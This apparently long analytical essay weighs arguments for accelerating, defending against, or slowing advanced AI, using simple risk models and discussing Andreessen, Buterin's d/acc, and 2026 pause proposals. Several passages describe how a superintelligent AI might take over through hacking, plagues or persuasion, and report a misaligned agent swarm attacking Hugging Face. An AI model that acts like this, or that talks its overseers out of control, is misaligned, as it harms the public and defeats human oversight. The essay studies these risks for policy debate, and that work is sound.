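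Another defence of the argument is that somebody will build advanced AI even if others hold back, which amounts to claiming that u is low. If u is zero, the safer path can't be the better choice unless delay loses nothing. But in the earlier example, where r was 20 per cent and delay lost little, the safer path needed an uptake of only about 11 per cent. The defence therefore works only if cooperation is close to impossible, not just if AI is hard to slow down. The fragile chip supply suggests that cooperation is more feasible than that, since a rule that binds a few suppliers also binds everyone who buys from them.

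The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, developers may still be able to choose a safer route to it. Somebody was always going to build passenger aircraft, but governments could still require inspections.

### Many competing AIs or one regulated monopoly

The argument from markets seems to me the best of the four, and it needs no physics.

1. Nobody knows enough to steer a system as complicated as an economy full of AI from the centre.
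2. Competition between many different attempts finds good solutions and corrects bad ones.
3. Regulation reduces the variety and tends to leave control with a few large firms.
4. Whoever held a monopoly on powerful AI could dominate everybody else.
5. So many competing AIs are safer than one regulated monopoly.

Andreessen bases the first premise on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the information an economy needs is too scattered among buyers and sellers for any planner to collect. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord support the second premise with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness.

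Suppose two companies start out the same size, and each year one stays the same size while the other triples. The industry doubles in the first year. By then the fast company has three-quarters of the business, so in the second year the industry grows by a factor of 2.5. If both companies had doubled each year, the industry would have kept growing by a factor of 2, because there would have been no faster company for competition to select.

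But competition selects for growth. If the second company tripled because it skipped its safety tests, competition would spread untested systems through the industry, and the arithmetic would be the same. Fisher's theorem supports the claim that markets adapt quickly, but whether people would welcome the changes depends on who bears the damage. In the conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, Jezos praised the American response to COVID because different states could try different policies and learn from one another, whereas China chose one policy for the whole country. The example is persuasive for mistakes of this kind, where much of the harm from a bad policy stayed in the state that tried it and other states could see it and avoid the same policy.

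Bayeslord argued that keeping models locked up creates a dangerous gap. If a few companies hold very capable systems while hospitals, banks and ordinary people have weak ones, anyone who steals or copies a strong system will find everyone else unprepared for it. He would release each new capability widely and early so that everyone's defences improve together. This is plausible for software, because when a model that finds security holes is available to everybody, the owners of the software can use it to look for holes too.

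A serious worry about regulation is that an industry can come to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a government licenses the training of large models. The officials need technical advice, and the people best able to give it work for the leading companies. After ten years the regulator may depend on those companies for its information and much of its staff. Strict rules may also suit the companies, because they can afford a department to deal with the paperwork and a three-person start-up can't. Andreessen said in the conversation that the European Union's data protection law had backfired in this way and strengthened the big incumbents.

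In most industries the result is high prices, but with AI a handful of companies and their partners in government might decide what machines tell people, and might be able to watch everyone. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord add that a hierarchy has no protection when the people at the top are corrupt. An honest regulator can build up powers that a dishonest successor inherits. If those powers included a monopoly on superintelligence, the public might never be able to take them back. That loss would be as permanent as many of the disasters that AI safety researchers fear, and any estimate of s has to include it.

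Critics of Andreessen have pointed to his financial interests. 404 Media objects that a debate conducted only through markets favours venture capitalists like him, and Mother Jones reports that his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. These interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't refute them. They also show that investors can have reason to lobby against rules as hard as incumbents lobby for them.

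A better reply is that the conclusion compares only two of the possibilities. Firms can compete under common safety rules, as airlines do. And a market without rules may still become concentrated if the best systems are too expensive for most firms to build. Bayeslord conceded in 2023 that he expected control to become more centralised if larger models kept improving with more computing power. Jezos thought that a shortage of data would stop the largest models from growing and leave room for many smaller, specialised ones. So competition alone could not guarantee their decentralised future, which also depended on how AI would scale.

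Racing also gives each developer a reason to test less than they would all prefer, because a developer that spends six months testing may lose its lead, while the harm from a disaster would fall on everyone. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 per cent with one developer, nearly 10 per cent with ten and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Competing AIs might catch one another's mistakes and lower these figures, but only if defending against a dangerous system is about as easy as attacking with one.

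That condition looks weakest for weapons. If one person in a million would use a freely available AI to make a deadly virus, 100 million users would include about 100 such people. Giving everybody else the same AI helps only if they can find and distribute a vaccine before the virus spreads, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Verdon and Leahy argued over a version of this problem on Machine Learning Street Talk, in a segment about publishing the designs of F16 fighter jets. Buterin's d/acc starts from the same imbalance between attack and defence.

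In the model, the market argument means that there is no safer path, because any path that seems safer carries its own risk of tyranny. How much this matters depends on the size of that risk. If capture raises s from 5 to 15 per cent in the earlier example, the uptake needed rises from 11 to about 33 per cent. If it raises s to 20 per cent, the safer path has no advantage left. The argument fails if someone finds a safer path that leaves power widely spread, because a concern for competition would then favour that path over a reckless race. It would still give governments a reason to be careful about how they slow AI down, if they do.

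### The record of earlier technology

The last argument is probably the one that persuades most people who call themselves accelerationists.

1. Technology has solved far more problems than it has caused.
2. In the past, people who predicted disaster from new technology were mostly wrong.
3. AI is another technology, and an unusually useful one.
4. So AI will probably do far more good than harm, and delaying it will cost lives.

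Andreessen lists problems that technology has addressed: starvation with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric light, cold with indoor heating, and pandemics with vaccines. He thinks the main problem of the last fifty years is that progress was too slow. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and describes deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed as "a form of murder".

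The first premise is broadly true, but one piece of evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its economic value, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The ratio compares inventors' gains with everyone else's, not benefits with harms, so a technology that did serious damage could have the same ratio.

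Other critics object to how the benefits of technology are shared. The manifesto describes the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the early nineteenth century, as howling at progress. But Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of them, told 404 Media that they were protesting against how employers used technology. Mother Jones doubts that the gains from AI would be shared fairly, and notes that people already know how to reduce maternal mortality and homelessness but often fail to pay for it. These are good reasons to care about distribution, but they are much less relevant to whether AI will kill everyone.

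The main difficulty with that question is that the record includes only mistakes people survived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, argued in a 2023 essay for TIME that the trial and error Barnett relies on stops working when a failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it. Engineers would then have to succeed on the first critical attempt, which they seldom do in any field.

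Suppose humanity has introduced 100 major technologies and none has destroyed it. If each had carried a 3 per cent chance of doing so, humanity would have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all, so a risk much above 3 per cent per technology looks unlikely. But if each had carried a 1 per cent chance, the probability of survival would have been about 37 per cent, and a clean record would be no great surprise.

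This favors the argument by treating all 100 technologies as alike. Electric light could never have killed everybody, but nuclear weapons and engineered viruses might, and we can infer very little from so few examples of that kind. The record is also biased, because if one of the technologies had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count them.

Andreessen still makes a fair point that caution has also done harm. He calls the failure to build nuclear power stations "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake" in Western society in his lifetime. That may be exaggerated, but the people who opposed those stations rarely counted the deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead. Delaying AI would have victims too, and politicians will be tempted to ignore them because nobody can name them. This is a reason to include c in the calculation, but calling delay murder counts the people AI would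 have saved and leaves out those whom AI built in haste might kill.

The track-record argument depends on a low r. If r is 20 per cent, an impressive history of vaccines and electric light is no reason to reject a safety measure that sacrifices little value. Even a fairly low r may not be low enough to justify full speed. Suppose the fast path has a risk of 3 per cent, the safer path has a risk of 1 per cent, and delay loses 1 per cent of the value. The safer path is then the better choice if the chance of uptake is above about 49 per cent. To justify full speed, an accelerationist has to show that r is so small that there is hardly any risk left to remove, that delay would lose a great deal of value, or that others won't cooperate. A general history of technology can't establish any of these for AI.

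## The d/acc argument for building defences first

The e/acc case for many competing AIs is weakest where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered viruses. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc begins with that difficulty. His essays of 2023 and 2025 together make an argument in five steps:

1. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them.
2. Where attack is easy, a society sooner or later suffers a catastrophe or submits to a protector who never gives up power.
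3. Companies in search of profit will not build enough protection by themselves.
4. So people should deliberately speed up protective technologies.
5. They should prefer protection that works without a central authority, because otherwise they may create the permanent protector they wanted to avoid.

The second step makes this an argument about politics as well as safety. Buterin wants defence like that of democratic Switzerland, and contrasts it with the castles of medieval feudalism. A castle is defensive too, but it belongs to a lord, and the peasants have to obey him to get inside. The claim is only that free societies survive more easily where a small group can protect itself. Easy defence doesn't guarantee freedom, since Afghanistan's mountains have helped defeat several invaders without making the country liberal.

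### The balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. If a defender has to spend £3 to counter every £1 an attacker spends, the balance favours attack. If 30p is enough, it favours defence. The number of attackers also matters. At £3 to £1, a defender with ten times as much money as each attacker can afford to stop three of them, but not four. AI could therefore make the world more dangerous by giving more people the means to attack, even if the ratio stayed the same.

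For biology, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that detect the virus in a single breath. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months, although simulations show it might have been five times worse than Covid.

He doesn't work out how these layers combine, but some invented numbers show how they could. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in an undefended city, and filtering halves that. Suppose also that the 60 per cent who follow the advice each pass on 60 per cent less. The average number of new infections per case is then

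3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96.

An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. Without the filters it would be 1.92, and cases would nearly double in each round of infection. Even if the careful 60 per cent infected nobody, the number without filters would be 1.2. The outbreak therefore shrinks only because of the filters, which work without anyone having to identify the virus or obey an order. Against something as contagious as measles, where one case can cause about 15 others, the same measures would bring the number down only to 4.8, so the city would need a vaccine quickly. In Buterin's story, any modern medical facility can make one within weeks.

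In software, the attacker starts with an advantage because one flaw is enough to get in. If an attacker can find ten of a program's flaws, and the owners have independently found and fixed 90 per cent of all the flaws, the chance that they have fixed all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. If a better tool then lets the attacker find twenty flaws and the owners fix 99 per cent, the owners' chance of being safe rises to about 82 per cent. The same tool can thus shift the balance towards defence, provided that the owners search thoroughly and everyone installs the fixes.

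Formal verification could go further. A programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof. Buterin hopes that AI will make this practical for far more software. He said in September 2026 that he was betting about 90 per cent of his net worth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrency, according to *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, an article in the Argentine business outlet iProUP. The bet shows he is sincere, but someone who made his fortune in cryptocurrency would have much of it at stake anyway. A proof covers only what the specification mentions, so it won't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

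### An older idea about the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom named the idea behind d/acc "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He advised holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. One of his examples was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He wanted defences to be in place before many independent powers had nanotechnology weapons.

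Jonas Sandbrink and his co-authors developed this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They pointed out that attempts to make innovation responsible usually deal with one technology at a time, although one technology can change the risk from another. A safety feature can make a dangerous product safer, a defence can protect people from it, and a substitute can make it unnecessary. Clean energy is a substitute for coal, and tool AI would be one for superintelligent agents.

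Both versions include slowing down the dangerous technologies. Buterin wrote much less about that half in his 2023 essay, and he later admitted that it offered little beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. His own addition is the requirement to keep defence decentralised.

### Why Buterin wants both defence and decentralisation

Buterin objects to letting a government run the defence, because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. He takes his examples from Covid. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which he says may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Compulsory distancing and vaccination produced a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

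Nobody has established where the virus came from, so its origin is weaker evidence than the WHO's mistake. The mistake is relevant because people neglect filtering and ventilation if an authority tells them to worry about surfaces instead. But governments also paid for much of the work on vaccines, so the pandemic does not prove that defence goes better without government.

He has the same worry about AI companies. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes his objection to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would race ahead of less trusted rivals and then press for a worldwide halt. He expected the laboratories to come to distrust one another, and argued for spreading defensive capacity more widely. In October 2026 he warned of a society in which nationality and credentials decide which AI models a person may use. iProUP reports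 that he would rather restrict what a model can do than who can use it.

The opposite course is to spread AI widely and hope that many systems will keep one another in check. Buterin thinks this might prevent a dictatorship by one group, but leaves everybody exposed to attack until somebody offers protection in return for power. He also doubts that the systems would stay roughly equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that a small lead stays proportionally the same if every AI grows exponentially, but widens if growth is faster than exponential.

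A small lead in capability can widen greatly if more capable AIs grow faster in percentage terms. If two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, the stronger AI will have reached 110 by the time the weaker one reaches 10. It will then be 11 times as capable, up from 1.1 times at the start. With ordinary exponential growth at the same percentage rate for both, the stronger AI would have reached only 11.

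Nielsen shares the doubt, because information industries so often end with one or two winners. Naam (2026), a technologist who wants AI capabilities spread as widely as possible, disagrees in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He thinks competition between closed laboratories, along with freely downloadable models, wears away any monopoly. He also wants developers to use their AIs to check each other's. But he said he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. So he and Buterin differ mainly over whether a single system could get far enough ahead to pose that risk, and experience with ordinary software companies is weak evidence on that question.

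### Telling defence from attack

D/acc can guide action only if people can recognise a defensive technology, which Nielsen thinks is surprisingly hard. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a group that withholds it can let its enemies die. He suggests asking whose interest a technology serves, but admits this is tricky too, because people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe it is for everyone's good.

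Some defences encourage attack. A country with a perfect missile shield could launch a first strike without fearing retaliation, so its neighbours would be right to feel less safe.

Buterin concedes that any such classification will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring attack, and nuclear power as good for people but neutral between attack and defence. D/acc can still work despite many borderline cases, because a funder only has to rank the projects it might pay for. One way to rank them is to imagine each technology in everybody's hands, including those of the worst people. Clean indoor air for everybody would put nobody in more danger, whereas giving everybody the ability to design viruses would endanger everyone. The missile shield is harder to judge, because the result depends on whether all countries get one at the same time.

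The difficult cases are the ones closest to AI. Buterin supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI when it deliberately left advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. He wanted the world to have time to review old code and verify new code. But finding a security hole to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in, so a model that is bad at attacking software may also be bad at helping owners of insecure software protect it.

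Decentralisation can make this worse. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a sympathetic response on the forum LessWrong, describes decentralisation as a preference for technology that a small group can deploy over technology that needs a large one. That would include equipment that lets any clinic make a vaccine, but also much of what a small group needs to make a virus. When defence and decentralisation conflict, a supporter of d/acc has to decide which matters more.

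### Choosing what comes first

Recognising a defence is only useful if people can build it before the attack. Verdon, alias Beff Jezos, debated Buterin on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. The programme notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), published on 25 March, centre on whether anyone can steer acceleration or whether it is beyond human control. The discussion ranges from thermodynamics to artificial life. It spends about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and about eight on whether to slow AI down. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presented the debate again in April to the firm's wider audience.

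The two men's published positions are closer than the billing suggests. Both distrust concentrated power, and neither wants a single company or government to own advanced AI. They disagree about steering, which Verdon regards as a form of control. Six weeks before the podcast came out, Buterin wrote that developing AGI should mean "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow", as quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

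Past cases partly support Buterin. Nielsen points out that people have given up asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer, even though large industries profited from them. None of this required anyone to control the whole economy. But in each case, people restricted the product only after it had done damage. D/acc would require acting before the damage, which is harder because the threat is still only a prediction.

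The other obstacle is financial, because safety is what economists call a public good. When one person pays for it, others benefit without paying, so companies supply too little. Nielsen gives the example of the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, and he complains that Buterin's first essay never explained how to change the market.

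By 2025 Buterin had a partial answer, which was to fund public goods without letting a central body choose them. One method he has helped to develop is quadratic funding. A common pot tops up people's donations so that a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where each c is one person's donation. If the pot is large enough, a hundred people who give £1 each raise £10,000, while one person who gives £100 raises only £100. The formula rewards broad support, so it suits a vaccine better than a rich man's hobby.

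It also rewards popularity. Buterin admits that projects have to campaign hard and that unglamorous background software gets nothing. In an earlier essay he noted that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war, which is a deeper problem for d/acc. He tried letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated it. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other projects, but someone still has to choose protection as the result to fund.

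AI could do some of the work. Before releasing a powerful new model, a developer could use part of its capacity to find software flaws or design vaccines, giving defenders a head start. Governments could pay for this or make it a condition of release. AI could speed up defences that consist mostly of thinking, such as software repairs, much more than those that must be manufactured and installed, such as air filters. Suppose a defence takes one year to design and three years to manufacture and install. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls only from 4 years to 3.1, because manufacturing and installation take as long as before.

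Giving defenders a head start also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. If only large banks and government agencies get the new model early, a small hospital remains exposed, and the world moves a little closer to the classes of access that Buterin fears. Naam argues that broad access is the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. He may be right about the hospital, but attackers would get the model on the same day as the hospital did.

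### Defences against a more capable AI

The hardest test for d/acc is an AI that is better than its opponents at nearly everything. Buterin considers how such an AI might take over and proposes a defence against each route: secure software in case it hacks computers, protection against disease in case it releases a plague, and better ways to check information in case it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another.

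Some of these defences would hold up well. A correct proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind remains correct when a superintelligence attacks the program, and a good filter stops a virus particle no matter who designed the virus. These defences are attractive because the defender doesn't have to outthink the attacker. But an AI could still get around them by exploiting something the specification left out, tampering with the hardware, or finding a route nobody had considered.

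Defence is much weaker against persuasion. In a passage from his 2023 essay that Nielsen quotes, Buterin compares a superintelligence under human command to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. He expects the adult could talk the child into signing a release. Training an AI to persuade is also easier than training one to protect people from persuasion, because a developer can count how many people changed their minds more easily than measure whether they were right to. Defenders could ask another AI for help, but they could trust it only if it were aligned. Good defences can reduce the harm that a misaligned AI does, but developers would still need to work on alignment.

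People might also lose control without any attack. Buterin argues that when civilisations compete, those that leave decisions to machines will outperform those in which humans insist on staying in charge. Nielsen objects that chess computers are far better than people but show no sign of taking over the world championship. The example isn't very reassuring, because the championship excludes computers, whereas usually no rule will stop a company from letting an AI run its warehouses.

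Buterin's long-term solution is for people to become more capable themselves. He would build AI as tools now, then connect people to it more closely through devices such as brain-computer interfaces, until humans and machines together form the superintelligence. Nielsen is more pessimistic. He thinks technology gives control to whoever makes the tools, even open-source ones, since hardly anybody has the skill or time to modify them. That lack of control would be worse with an implant people depended on to think than with a web browser.

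Nielsen's main objection is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, ignorance may be the only protection, and d/acc has no plan for preserving it. Faster research, even research meant for defence, could lead people to discover them sooner. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, so the objection is more a reason to be selective about which science to accelerate than a refutation of d/acc.

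### If the defences are not ready in time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who warned that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. The defence in the earlier example would then arrive slightly late even with AI doing the design, since it takes 3.1 years. People can close the gap by building the defence faster or by delaying the danger.

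Buterin prefers legal liability, his first measure, to detailed regulation because rules about particular technologies quickly go out of date. For example, California's proposed law SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model for a reported $6 million.

He would first hold users liable, since they decide what an AI does and liability would give them a reason to prefer tools that keep checking what they want. Many users could not pay for a disaster, so he would also hold developers liable, along with companies that offer AI as a service. His most original suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. A company would secure its laboratory or data centre more carefully if it might have to pay for the damage an AI did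 with it.

Liability is less effective against the largest risks because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. If the disaster killed everybody, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Buterin acknowledges that liability also leaves a gap for armed forces, which are largely above the law and which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

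One version of his stronger measure, the temporary cut of 90 to 99 per cent in computing power, would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer laptops would be exempt. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's machines alone. This partly addresses Verdon's fear of regulators who control the chips, but three institutions could still shut down the whole industry.

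The effect would wear off as algorithms improved. If better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, they would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and he calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps". He thinks the time gained would still be valuable, because a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of repairing software but is unlikely to be true of rebuilding the ventilation in every school.

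By November 2026 Buterin had come to support slowing down outside emergencies too. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports a post he wrote days after Americans in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, many of them meant to limit construction. Buterin thought a slowdown in the growth of computing power "seems quite net good", and said he could defend this without any "doomer arguments". He argued that better algorithms would let existing data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that the world needed the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also argued that delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year, because many other things hold science back.

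This is deceleration in the ordinary sense, applied to the most capable AI. It fits within d/acc because Buterin wants to slow one branch of technology so that others can get ahead of it, and he still objects to slowing technology in general. In the simple model's terms, he thinks c, the value lost to delay, is small. Barnett, given his hopes for general-purpose agents, would say that Buterin underestimates it.

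Defences also need much less agreement than a slower path does. A city that filters its air is safer even if its neighbours don't filter theirs, whereas a laboratory that pauses alone may only lose its lead. Good defences would also weaken the case for delay. In the earlier example, with risks of 20 and 5 per cent and little lost to delay, the safer path needed uptake of about 11 per cent. If defences cut both risks by two-fifths, to 12 and 3 per cent, that path would need about 20 per cent. A supporter of d/acc could therefore consistently want to slow AI down now but not once the defences are in place.

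## The argument for slowing down or stopping

Buterin wants to slow AI down so that defences can get ahead of it. Other people want to slow it because they doubt that anyone can yet control the most capable systems, however good the world's air filters and software become. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developing AI as fast as possible carries a high risk of catastrophe.
2. People could use the time gained by a slowdown to lower that risk.
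3. Enough developers and states would keep to a slowdown for it to last that long.

In the simple model, these claims mean that r is high, s is well below r, and u is high enough. The conclusion that people should slow down also depends on c, because a slowdown that works could still lose more than it saves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for accepting the first premise. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. He feared that this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to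 take over the entire internet. He knows these systems unusually well, but he also has a commercial interest in how people see them. The damage he puts a figure on, hundreds of billions of dollars, is far short of extinction.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn from them. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gained "even an extra year or two" and people spent it on alignment.

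Barnett would reply that there is little risk to remove. Others think Amodei is too hopeful. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. The second premise therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment needs thirty years of research, two extra years will hardly lower the risk, and people who accept the first premise will want a much longer delay than Amodei does.

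### Pause, pace or ban

A conditional pause stops development at a stated point until developers pass a stated test. Under a coordinated slowdown, development continues but everyone limits its speed. An indefinite ban stops development with no end date.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of conditional pauses. Its leaders want industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people, and developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

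OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a more precise measure than whether a model "seems" superhuman. But after a model has learned to predict text, developers also improve it by rewarding it for completing tasks. That can make it much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity, so a limit would need other tests too. OpenAI accepts this and proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations.

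Amodei prefers a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), these would require risk assessments both when a company starts training a model and when it releases one, independent tests and audits, and evaluators with nearly as much access as an employee. The authorities could halt the training of a model that did not meet the safety standard for its capabilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

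That wait would matter more as AI research became faster. Suppose a company produces a new model every 90 days and immediately uses it to build the next. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 165 days. If AI later cut the 90 days to 10, the company could produce 36 models a year without the rule but only four with it. The real effect would be weaker, because the company could keep using the older model during the wait. Still, a rule like this strongly limits the runaway progress that Amodei fears while hardly affecting slow progress.

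In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. Governments would monitor advanced chips and be prepared, as a last resort, to destroy data centres that break the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so r is close to 1 and a slightly slower race would end the same way.

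A statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. It had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The proposal falls between a ban and a conditional pause, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but nobody can say when or whether they will be met.

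More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a much smaller request in July 2026. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they said that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this prepares for a slowdown without asking for one now. Someone unsure of the first premise can sign the letter, because the tools are worth having if there is a fair chance of needing them.

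The labels don't show whether someone who opposes a pause would still oppose one that every country joined. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. If every country paused, only the last two reasons would still apply. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want such a pause. If he would, he differs from the supporters of a pause mainly about u. If he wouldn't, he also thinks that s is already low enough or that c is large.

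### Would progress pile up during a pause?

Critics of a pause argue that it would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because chips and algorithms keep improving while the largest training runs are on hold. If the available computing power doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after a two-year pause developers could train a model with 36 times the effective computing power used for the last one. They would skip the models in between, whose minor failures might have warned them of a serious one.

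A government could reduce the jump by limiting chips and data centres as well as training, or by lifting the pause gradually. Six successive models, each with about 1.8 times the effective computing power of the one before, would produce the same total increase.

Even if progress caught up suddenly after a pause, AI would be no further ahead than it would have been without one. In this example, the factor of 36 is reached after two years either way. The world would lose experience with the intermediate models but gain two years to work on the existing ones before anything stronger appears. The objection is therefore strongest when there is little left to learn from the existing models. If Amodei is right about current models, it is a better reason to reject the pause proposed in 2023 than to reject a pause now.

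Anthropic's own slowdown shows this effect on a small scale. The company has postponed the main training of its next model, but its smaller internal research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this research will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. A six-week postponement therefore delays the company's progress by less than six weeks.

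### Falling behind less careful rivals

If only careful developers slow down, careless ones take the lead. Rules can accidentally have the same effect if they cover companies that admit they are building dangerous systems but not those that say they are only making useful tools.

How long a company can safely wait on its own depends on its lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A company in that position can wait a few more weeks on its own, but it would need an agreement to wait the year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

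The agreement might not last. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Whether the comparison fits depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is.

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10. If both wait, they reach it safely and share it. A company that races alone takes the whole prize unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of reaching the prize first. In a catastrophe, each company loses 10, and a catastrophe is equally likely whether one or both race. The table gives the average result for one company.

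| | 10% risk of catastrophe | 40% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | 5 | 5 |
| **It races and its rival waits** | 8 | 2 |
| **Both race** | 3.5 | −1 |
| **It waits and its rival races** | −1 | −4 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by breaking the agreement even if it is sure the other will keep it, so somebody has to punish cheats. At 40 per cent, a company that trusts its rival to wait does better by waiting too, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. The change comes at 25 per cent, above which an agreement needs reliable information more than punishment.

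This is a good reason to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in September. But thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators the full access that an employee has, partly to protect valuable secrets.

The table also assumes that both companies estimate the same risk. If one puts it at 10 per cent and the other at 40, the more worried company will expect the other to race, and so will race too. Persuading the least worried developer may therefore do more for a slowdown than worrying the most worried one further. A company that counts only its own losses will also count less harm from a catastrophe than the public would suffer, which gives governments a reason to impose penalties even when the risk is high.

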